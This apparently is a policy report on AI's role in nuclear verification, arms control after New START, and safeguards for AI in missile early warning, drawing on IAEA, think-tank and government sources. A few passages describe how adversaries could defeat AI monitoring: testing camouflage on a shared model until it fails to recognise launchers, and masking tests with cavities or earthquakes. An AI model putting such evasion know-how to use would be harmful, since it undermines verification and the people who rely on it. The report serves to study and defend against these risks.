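An analyst who suspects a secret nuclear test, an undeclared uranium plant or more missile launchers than a treaty allows usually has days or months to check, instead of a few minutes. AI already does part of this work, mostly by sorting through data that people then review.

### Small explosions and earthquakes

Seismologists can usually tell large underground explosions from large earthquakes by comparing their compression and shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another, which produces relatively stronger shear waves. Small events are harder to tell apart because only nearby stations record them clearly, and because mines and quarries add many blasts.

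In August 1997 American officials suspected Russia of a small nuclear test after a seismic event near its Arctic test site. Seismologists located the event under the sea, well away from the site, and by November the CIA had concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion.

*Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific* (2025) compares several programs that classify seismic recordings as earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as landslides, or noise. It uses about 200,000 recordings from the American Pacific Northwest, covering more than 70,000 events. Some programs used features that people had designed. Others were neural networks that learned from the raw signal or from a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time.

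QuakeXNet-2D, one of the spectrogram networks, scans a day of data from one sensor in nine seconds on an ordinary computer. The worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests is designed to have 170 seismic stations. If each had one sensor, the same computer could scan a day of data from all of them in about 26 minutes.

The network should be just as fast in other regions, but it may be less accurate. It was trained on the rock and blasts of one region, and a secret test would probably take place somewhere else. The researchers checked their models on surface events from around the world and on blasts recorded at close range, which is a reasonable start. They also released the trained network, so other groups can test it on their own data.

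*Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) goes further and sorts seismic events into seven categories, with separate ones for nuclear and chemical explosions. That distinction is hard to trust from ground motion alone, because a buried nuclear device and an equally powerful conventional charge shake the ground in much the same way. Radioactive gas is better evidence that an explosion was nuclear. Both projects are research rather than working systems for monitoring a test ban.

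### Cameras and satellite images

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, rely on inspections, cameras, seals and samples. In 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each camera took one picture every ten minutes, inspectors would have more than 70 million pictures a year to review.

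Most of those pictures show nothing happening. Inspectors look for the few that show activity, such as a crane moving a container of spent fuel, and compare them with what the operator declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had authorised software based on deep learning (large neural networks) for this review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The report says the software saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure.

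Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, are now introducing a similar tool across the EU. In one six-month period, it cut the number of events that inspectors had to review closely by 98%, from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre, the European Commission's research service, developed the tool.

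*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps inspectors find relevant surveillance images. No ready-made model recognises the relevant objects, and facilities differ greatly, so inspectors train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, extracts the features of each image. A much smaller classifier then learns from the inspectors' labels to identify relevant images. To save labour, the tool selects the images that would be most useful to label and copies each label to similar images.

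This design avoids much of the distribution shift that weakens missile detectors, because the camera is fixed and the model only has to work on one scene. It also needs no examples of theft, because the model learns to find ordinary activity, which is plentiful, and an inspector decides whether that activity matches the declaration.

The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but the 11 events alone could not prove that. Even if all 11 were relevant and the tool missed none, its true miss rate could be as high as about 24%. However, inspectors test the models at length and have other ways to detect a diversion, such as checking seals and measuring the material.

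Software that lets inspectors search pictures by typing a description is still at the research stage. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial during a training exercise, in which the software processed the pictures overnight.

AI also helps the IAEA analyze satellite images, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a common method called change detection, a program lines up two images of the same site and marks differences, such as a new building or fresh excavation. Snow, shadows and crops also change, so the program needs examples of harmless differences.

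The IAEA does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for this work. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* reports that experts at a January 2025 workshop advised the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite images. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) still listed better change detection among the capabilities for which the agency wanted outside support.

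### Hidden facilities and illicit trade

A country building a secret plant may leave traces in trade records, scientific papers, company websites and satellite images. Software can collect and translate these, link companies that share an address or a director, and rank the results for an analyst. The IAEA already collects information automatically and has an analyst check each item. In 2025 it reported that machine learning was making this process more efficient, but gave no figures. In 2026 it was also still seeking support for tracking nuclear trade.

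The best measurement of this kind of search is for a different target, anti-aircraft missile sites. In 2017 Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find them in south-eastern China. It searched nearly 90,000 square kilometres of satellite images and produced a ranked list of about 2,100 candidates. Four novices reviewed the list in 42 minutes on average. That was about 81 times faster than searching by eye, and roughly as accurate.

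An anti-aircraft site has a distinctive layout, however, whereas a uranium enrichment plant can look like an ordinary factory or be built inside a mountain. Commercial technology may also help people hide such a plant. Shaw and colleagues concluded from their interviews that new technologies were weakening confidence that anyone could find a secret weapons programme.

Inspectors have to confirm a suspicion on the ground, whatever raised it. The IAEA (2024) reports that its staff visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found uranium particles produced by human activity at each. There is no public sign that AI prompted those visits.

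### Why a slow alert is easier to use

Suppose customs records cover a million shipments a year, ten of them illicit. A program that flags 90% of the illicit shipments and 0.1% of the others would produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so each alert would have less than a 1% chance of being real. Such an unreliable alert would be almost useless to a president with seven minutes to decide, but a customs office could use the program because it would have only about four alerts to check per working day.

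An officer then reads each file. If this review clears 99% of the innocent shipments, about ten false alerts remain alongside the nine real ones, and someone can open all 19 crates. The program does not have to be trustworthy alone, because each later check uses different evidence. Developers also get another labelled example from every crate opened, whereas missile-warning staff may never get an example of a mass attack.

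Missing something once is also less serious, because many violations last for years. If analysts have a 10% chance each month of noticing an undeclared missile base, they have a 92% chance of noticing it within two years (1 − 0.9^24). This assumes that each month's chance is independent of the others. If the base is under a roof that no satellite can see through, repeated satellite searches could all miss it for the same reason.

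The time available varies too. The IAEA plans its work partly around how long a country would need to complete each possible route to weapons material, and treats up to two years as near term. A country that already has highly enriched uranium could need only weeks.

More than 60 specialists discussed such differences at a meeting in February 2026. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists support for verification among the lower-risk uses of AI that governments should favour, but warns them to keep such tools from gradually being used for more sensitive decisions. With faster data, for example, a program approved for counting launchers over a month could easily end up showing a commander where they are during a crisis.

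### Hiding, forging and refusing

A country that wants to hide a nuclear test can set it off in a large cavity, which may weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to about 70. It could also try to mask the explosion with the seismic waves from an earthquake. Joshua Carmichael and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported in 2025 that a sensitive detector found a buried 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time. When an earthquake occurred within about 250 kilometres and 100 seconds of the explosion, the detection rate fell to 37%. A country could wait for an earthquake, but being ready to fire within 100 seconds would be difficult.

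Physical traces are harder to remove than visible ones. Iran cleaned up sites before inspectors arrived, and their samples still contained uranium.

Forgery is a newer problem for satellite images. Oak Ridge's report lists manipulated images among the risks, and experts at the IAEA's workshop warned about deepfakes. The IAEA has some protection because it can select images directly from suppliers' catalogues and compare photographs with radar images. A forger would have to alter both consistently and do the same for later images of the site. An image posted online by an unknown person has none of these protections.

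Having time to correct a mistake helps only if leaders use it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the United Nations Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, which had publicly cited such an attempt, invaded Iraq 13 days later. The war had other causes too. A false accusation could be even harder to withdraw if it seemed to come from an impartial machine.

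Accused governments may also reject a conclusion they cannot check. Both sides can examine a photograph or a uranium sample, but a neural network's score is not very persuasive. The summary of the IAEA's workshop states that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. This seems the right policy, for diplomatic reasons as much as technical ones.

Two rivals could instead agree on one model and each keep a copy, so that either side could run it on the disputed images and get the same result. But a side that wanted to cheat could test camouflage on its copy until the model failed to recognise a launcher. This is much harder to do against missile-warning software that is kept secret.

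Software also can't make up for lost access when a government shuts inspectors out. The head of the IAEA (2025) said that Iran adopted a law in mid-2025 suspending cooperation with the agency. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its Board that it had stopped all verification inside Iran in February. Inspectors had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for nearly a year, according to an IAEA (2026) Board document. Satellites can show lorries at a tunnel entrance, and AI might spot them sooner, but neither can measure the uranium inside.

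Governments may still be able to cooperate on the technical work. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, argues that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, could start with AI for safeguards because AI in nuclear command is too sensitive. Iran's case suggests that governments would cooperate most readily where suspicion is lowest.

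### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so most verification had ended before the treaty and its limits expired in February 2026.

The United States and Russia had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026). In August, as that period ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep New START's main terms. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and no talks were under way. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks,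 but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Satellites and AI could replace some of what the treaty provided, even without an agreement.

| What New START provided | Could satellites and AI replace it? |
|---|---|
| Counts of silos, bombers and missile submarines | Mostly, because they are large and return to known places |
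| Counts of mobile launchers | Partly, when the launchers leave their shelters |
| Counts of warheads on selected missiles | No, because inspectors had to stand next to the opened missile |
| Notice of movements and new weapons | Partly, and later |
| A promise not to hide weapons from the other side's satellites | No |

Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, which is a serious gap. A country with 200 submarine missiles that can each carry up to eight warheads could have 800 warheads at sea if it loaded four on each, or 1,600 if it loaded eight, and the submarines would look the same from space. Satellites also can't show whether a closed silo contains a missile.

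No public test seems to have measured how well AI counts launchers for an arms-control agreement. A program could miss fewer launchers by checking images taken on different days. If it missed 10% of 400 launchers in each image, it would miss 40 with one image but, if the misses were independent, an average of only 0.4 with three. More images would not help it find a launcher that never leaves its garage.

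The countries being watched could help by showing their weapons to satellites. The first START treaty, signed in 1991, let each side ask the other to display its mobile launchers in the open for satellites to count. Igor Morić and Matt Korda have proposed reviving this kind of cooperation for an agreement without inspectors on the ground. A government might open a chosen silo or roll out its launchers as a satellite passed, and AI would sort the images for human analysts.

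Any such arrangement has to let each side count the other's mobile launchers without helping it target them. A launcher can move far away within a day, so the two sides could release images only after a delay, or agree to display launchers and then let them disperse. Either method would keep the agreed images from revealing the launchers' current locations, but each country would still have its own satellites, and the displays would give it excellent pictures for training software to find the same launchers later.

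China would have the most to lose because its smaller force relies more on hiding. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, roughly eight times as many as China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A first agreement that included China would probably have to cover silos, since everyone already knows where they are.

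## Do safeguards or other measures offer the same benefit at less risk?

Governments can reduce the dangers of AI in early warning by restricting what the software does. They can also use measures that don't involve AI to make false alarms rarer or less dangerous. A safeguard inside a country's own system protects that country even if no rival knows about it, but a promise to a rival does much less good if the rival can't check it.

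### Limits inside the warning system

The most cautious option is to let AI look for faults but not for missiles. The program would compare sensor readings with their usual patterns and alert staff when a radar was drifting or a display didn't match the sensors. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures have caused several false alarms, including the American ones of 1979 and 1980. The program would not help when sunlight looks like a missile plume, since no equipment has failed. It could also contribute to a missed attack by flagging a working sensor as broken. Engineers can limit that danger by letting the program attach a caution to a warning but never delete or delay the warning. An auditor could confirm this restriction by tracing the program's connections.

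In an advisory role, the AI may label a track as a missile, but a person decides what to report, so the software can't raise an alarm alone. Automation bias may still lead staff to accept wrong advice, and Agahi notes that the software may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether a launch is a threat. The AI's role can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. If staff agree with its label 999 times in 1,000, a commander who is short of people may question whether the human check is still needed.

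Keeping one warning channel free of trained models guards against a common-cause error. For example, engineers could use a trained model on the satellite data and keep hand-written rules for the radars. The two channels would have to stay entirely separate, including their displays, because a fault in a shared display would affect both.

Requiring a trained detector and a hand-written method to agree would make the system less sensitive to dim targets. In infrared tests by Fu and colleagues, a trained detector found 87% of the targets in one collection, and the oldest hand-written method found 70%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would confirm about 61% of the targets, compared with 76% for two separate trained detectors. A ballistic missile's plume is much brighter, so the loss would be much smaller. Auditors could verify this safeguard fairly easily because they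 would only need to establish that one channel contains no learned model, not that a learned model is reliable.

Showing operators the raw data helped in 1979, when officers rejected the false attack warning because some sensor reports reached them directly. Staff also need to know what the sensors can't detect. Under the STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed, a theatre warning unit must report any outage expected to exceed two minutes, including its cause and when it will likely end. The unit may rate its satellite coverage of a region green only if two infrared satellites view the whole region from different angles. An AI display could show these outages and coverage ratings beside each confidence score.

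Showing staff the raw data on every event would overwhelm them, because the Space Force tracks about nine potential missile events an hour. Showing it for only the few events that reach a conference is more practical. Even then, a president with seven minutes can't study sensor tracks, so the raw data would mainly help the warning teams. A short line on the screen, such as "radars working, no missiles detected", might be most useful to a president.

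Engineers can also run a new model beside the old system and compare the results before anyone relies on the new model. Hayes describes periods when two American satellite ground stations operate in parallel with only one in charge, so the arrangement would be familiar. Six months at the Space Force's monthly figures would supply about 39,000 false alarms but only about 32 real events. A model that missed none of the 32 could still have a true miss rate of up to 9%. The trial also wouldn't show how staff behave once they trust the model. It would need strict isolation, since the 1979 alarm began when test software reached live screens.

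Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, suggest a shutdown switch, like the one technology companies promised in Seoul in 2024 for models that pose intolerable risks. In a warning system, the switch would be safe to use only if the older software was still running and staff still practised with it. A government that bought AI to save money on staff and equipment would be tempted to retire the older software and end the practice.

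### Reviews and laws

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct a new kind of review, designed with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. The Initiative thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. It also worries that the people who build the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

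A review can find problems that no single office would notice, such as one model processing data for two supposedly independent channels. But its findings soon go out of date. If reviewers come every five years and developers update a model every three months, they examine only one version in 20. Reviewers might do more good by examining how engineers approve updates.

Su and colleagues date an American fail-safe review to 2022 and recommend that future reviews cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. Its findings do not appear to be public, and no government appears to have announced an AI-focused review since the Initiative's appeal. Rivals would have to take a secret review on trust, though Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states that already cooperate could agree on how to assess the risks.

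The main American legal provision on AI in nuclear command is one sentence in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. It sets a US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the US Code, gives the full wording. The provision mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, but not the sensors and software that inform those decisions.

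Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, reads it the same way. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* explains that the policy allows AI in early warning while reserving decisions on nuclear use for humans. The provision is also weak. Its title, as listed in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase lawmakers normally use for opinions rather than commands. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not cover warning either.

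Executive policy goes further than the law. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions. Informing those decisions presumably includes early warning. General Cotton made a similar commitment in 2025, but a president can change such a policy without Congress's approval.

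More recent American measures deal with military AI in general. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 creates a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to LawAI. A June 2026 draft of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Pentagon to maximise its use of AI "to the extent practicable" and also to ensure "continuous and rigorous human oversight". These aims can conflict in a warning system, because having a person check every result limits how much work the software can take over.

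### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement with no provision for inspections. It covered only the final decision, so software could screen every warning and write every recommendation without violating it.

Su and colleagues surveyed the positions of all nine nuclear-armed states in October 2025. The table combines their findings with the votes on a UN resolution that December, as given in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*.

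| State | Public position on AI and nuclear weapons | UN vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Against |
| Britain and France | Human control of actions that inform or execute decisions | Against |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Abstained |
| Russia | No clear official position | Against |
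| Pakistan | Endorsed an international blueprint on responsible military AI | Abstained |
| India | No clear official position | Abstained |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position | Against |

The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the nuclear decision was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the technology. That reassurance might no longer hold as the technology improves.

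The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes beyond the American and Chinese statement. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

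Britain and France voted against a text that quoted their own pledge, so voting against it did not necessarily mean opposing human control. They may have disliked its request to publish policies, or its statement that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", but the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general.

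The General Assembly resolution doesn't bind governments, and it created no body to check compliance. Its main practical effect was to put the subject on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. RSIS, a Singaporean research school, values it as a platform for further talks, while *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, emphasises rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

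That divide remained on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and specifically mentioned AI in early warning, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference. Two weeks earlier, talks on autonomous conventional weapons had ended in a weak agreement because of opposition from the United States, Russia and others, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

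Some opposition to these pledges comes from countries without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues found that officials there feared a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their objections kept the promise out of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI.

### What the human in the loop sees

A government could keep its promise of human control over launches and still leave its leaders badly misinformed. If a program discards the track of a real missile, nobody is asked to make a decision. If it labels a false track "99% missile", the president decides on bad evidence.

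The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful human control if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that people need AI to keep up.

Governments have considered a stricter test for conventional weapons. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, states consider it necessary for humans to have "sufficient information" about a weapon's capabilities and the situation in which they use it. The report also lists the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system. A similar test for nuclear warning could require that officers have one display that doesn't use machine learning, that every AI assessment identify the sensors it relied on, and that no program remove a report supported by another sensor.

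Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Each government could check that its own system follows them, but checking a rival's system would be much harder because inspectors who examined the software could also learn how to deceive it.

### Sharing procedures and data

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with each other. He argues that each state adjusts its forces to its rivals' behaviour, yet these states have no common vocabulary for warning, and even allies lack one in many respects. He regards sharing as the minimum first step in meeting a legal duty to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war.

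Governments could prevent one side's false alarm from frightening the other by telling each other how they respond to warnings. In June 1980 American bomber crews started their engines after a faulty chip caused a false warning. A Soviet officer who knew that this was a routine response to an unconfirmed warning would have had less reason to suspect an attack. But an attacker who knows the procedures can exploit them, for example by jamming the radars if a warning needs radar confirmation. Governments could reduce that risk by sharing the sequence of steps but keeping the technical thresholds secret.

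A rival could partly check the shared procedures by watching what happened after missile tests, though behaviour might differ in a crisis. Hayes's idea is still a proposal, and even the American instruction became public only because his institute requested it under freedom-of-information law.

Sharing warning data with a rival could correct errors that procedures can't. Two countries rarely use the same sensors and software, so a fault in one system is unlikely to appear in the other. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers monitored shared warning data together in Colorado, in case the date change disrupted computers. The two presidents agreed later that year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A country that was attacking could send false data or none, so reassurance from a rival would always be weaker evidence than a country's own radar. The dialogue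 on nuclear risks that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised in November 2026 could revive the idea of a shared centre.

### Giving up launch on warning

A government could reduce the danger from false alarms more by changing its launch policy than by improving its software. In the formula F × L + D, a classifier that halves the number of false alarms (F) halves the danger of a mistaken launch. A leader who always waits for an explosion before launching reduces the chance of launching on a false alarm (L) to almost zero, however bad the software is.

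Supporters of launch on warning reply that giving it up could invite attack, because an enemy would expect to destroy the missiles in their silos. The strength of this argument depends on where a country keeps its weapons. Without launching on warning, a country with 400 warheads in silos and 700 on submarines at sea would still have 740 after an attack that destroyed 90% of its silos. The attacker may have used 800 warheads, two per silo, to destroy 360, and would still face devastating retaliation. If the same share of silos were destroyed, a country with 1,000 warheads in silos and 100 at sea would have only 200 left. An attacker with a good missile defence might take that risk.

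The argument is therefore fairly weak for a country with many submarines, such as the United States, and more serious for one that relies on silos. Both also face the risk that an attack kills the leaders or cuts their communications before they can give an order, so a country that plans to wait needs protected communications and a clear line of succession.

Rivals can't verify a promise to wait before launching. They could verify a physical step, such as storing warheads away from the missiles. But in a crisis, each side would want to be the first to put its warheads back, and the other could mistake this for preparation to attack.

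No nuclear-armed state seems close to giving up the option to launch on warning. Su and colleagues conclude that states with such postures appear to be holding on to them more firmly. They quote a retired Chinese missile officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. India is reportedly negotiating to buy a long-range warning radar from Russia, and some analysts think India is building the ability to launch on warning.

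The US Congress wrote a minimum of 400 land-based missiles into the US Code in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The law doesn't require anyone to launch on warning, but it preserves the missile silos that are the main reason for doing so.

### Other measures that need no AI

More survivable forces would let leaders wait before launching, even if they hadn't promised to. As the earlier example showed, a leader whose missiles would mostly survive an attack can demand much stronger evidence before launching, and this doesn't depend on a classifier working. But such forces are expensive, and missile submarines take many years to build. A rival who sees new submarines or mobile launchers also can't be sure they are only for retaliation.

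Hotlines can help explain an accident, but they are less useful for ruling out an attack. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that an alarm is real and calls the rival. An innocent rival would always deny attacking, and a guilty one might deny it 90% of the time. A denial should therefore lower the leader's estimate only to 47%. The call helps more if the rival can give details that can be checked, such as the path of a single missile fired by mistake.

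Hotlines also depend on leaders being willing to use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the accident for two days. The Institute for Security and Technology is developing CATALINK, a resilient global communications system that could help if existing lines failed, but not if a government chose to stay silent.

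Launch notification cheaply removes a common source of confusion. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to observe the 1988 agreement. Notices don't help with computer faults or accidental launches, and in 1995 Norway's notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. An attacker could also announce a test to disguise a strike, though this would hardly explain a large salvo.

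Adding conventional sensors addresses the same problem as AI and may solve it better. In the earlier calculations, adding a second, independent channel increased an alarm's credibility far more than making one channel ten times better. New sensors can also detect missiles whose signals never reach the old ones, which software can't do.

However, sensors cost far more than software. The Pentagon plans to spend thousands of times as much on its low-orbit network as the Space Force budgeted for its missile-track classifier. Sensors also take years to build, may help a country find its rival's forces, and produce more data than staff can examine without better software. A classifier could be worth its small price to help staff who already have two independent channels, but it is a poor substitute for the second one.

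## How do analysts weigh the benefits against the risks?

Hardly any analyst wants a computer to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, calls that idea absurd in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, his 2025 article for the Texas National Security Review, but he considers it uncontroversial for a nuclear planner's word processor to suggest the end of a sentence. Most serious proposals, including those for early warning, fall between these two examples.

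### Judging one use at a time

In 2021 Hruby and Miller separately assessed each possible use of AI in nuclear forces. They rated AI for communications and decision-support tools as relatively low in risk and probably stabilising. They advised against automated retaliation and wanted a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understood the technology better. On early warning, they noted that comparing satellite and radar data faster would leave leaders more time, but only if the software was accurate.

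Hruby and Miller reason that if an attack damaged part of a communications network, AI could quickly find another route for messages. This could improve stability, because a government that can still reach its forces has less reason to escalate, and an enemy gains less from attacking the network. But they also warn that stability could suffer if only some nuclear-armed states become good at using AI to attack or defend networks.

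Lin is more sceptical about decision support. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table presents them as questions and applies them to three uses.

| Question | Predicting which parts will fail | Filtering missile tracks | Recommending a response to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a mistake do little harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Do companies already use something similar? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
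| Do people have time to review the output? | Yes | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
| Can anyone check the output against the truth? | Yes | For single launches, but not for a mass attack | No |
| Could the system work without the AI? | Yes | Yes, if older software keeps running | Yes, if staff keep practising |
| Could something else prevent the worst outcome? | Yes | Partly, through a separate radar channel | Only the president's own judgement |

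Using AI for maintenance does well on every question, while using it to recommend a response does badly on most of them. This conflicts with Hruby and Miller's favourable view of decision support. One reason may be that they wrote before chatbots could draft a president's options and before crisis simulations showed how inconsistent such advice can be.

Lin says his conditions have no common unit, so analysts can't trade them off exactly. Still, he says a use is more likely to make sense the more of them it meets. That is a reasonable first check, but counting the conditions gives them all the same weight, so a use that fails the one on catastrophic stakes could still meet the other five.

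### The case for using more AI

Depp and Scharre make a conditional case for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). Both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making a country's ability to retaliate more resilient, since both would strengthen deterrence.

Most of the conditions analysts set for using AI concern how people work with it. They think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly notice its mistake. They also think the wording of a report matters. If software detects a crew fueling a missile, "fueling" is an accurate report, but "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that may be wrong in context. Someone who reads "fueling" is more likely to look for further information.

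In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it was still making progress on uses such as protecting NC3 from hackers. They also saw modest progress towards agreement on human control, mainly because China had endorsed the principle in 2024.

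Some officials have wanted to give AI a larger role in warning. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that humans should be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop" for detecting nuclear missiles, meaning that they would supervise the machine without making each decision. According to Hruby and Miller, he wanted to take advantage of the machine's speed.

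Robert Peters, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, is less interested in speed than in using AI to predict how an enemy would react. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) would leave every launch decision to humans. In his invented example, American forces consider destroying a naval base on China's Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model estimates a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam, and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

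Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But that is hard to test. To be 95% confident that the chance of a nuclear response was below 10%, analysts would need 29 similar crises in which no nuclear response occurred (0.9^29 ≈ 5%). Human experts have no such record either, so Peters could fairly reply that expert forecasts deserve no more trust than the model's. But a figure such as 2% looks more precise than an adviser's "unlikely", and may persuade a commander more than it should.

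### The case for caution

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, concludes that the risks of making nuclear decisions much faster, or of reducing human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits. Shanahan is a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Peters quotes this conclusion and agrees that humans must decide on launches, so they disagree less than one might expect.

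Shanahan expects AI to be very useful for designing warheads and keeping weapons safe, and accepts that it could improve early warning. He worries more about software outside NC3. An analyst might use a language model to help write an intelligence report that shapes a nuclear recommendation, without anyone telling the president about the model. Errors in one program could also spread to others that use its output. He therefore recommends the precautionary principle, which usually means that people who want to introduce a risky technology must first show it is safe.

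Sethi, a nuclear specialist based in New Delhi, gives more weight to speed and to rivals' fears. She points out that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it gave both sides time for a political solution. AI could give leaders information sooner, but it could also speed up fighting and leave less time for diplomacy. Peters would have software rate strike options, whereas Sethi suggests that governments might ban AI from generating policy options at all.

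These concerns are older than today's language models. Geist and Lohn drew on expert workshops for *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), written for the research organisation RAND. According to their abstract, as reprinted by OODA Loop, AI could weaken nuclear stability by 2040 even if the technology advanced only modestly. In its announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and was more concerned that AI might encourage people to take extreme risks. RAND added, in the version published by Space War, that in fortunate circumstances AI could also improve stability by making intelligence more accurate.

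The Texas National Security Review's spring 2026 issue, *Strategic Stability*, included a roundtable on AI, cyber weapons, precision missiles and other new technologies. In the *Introduction*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe the contributors as "collectively pessimistic in the short to medium term". The contributors expect new technologies to tempt countries to strike first, cause more misunderstandings and accidents, and push leaders towards snap judgements.

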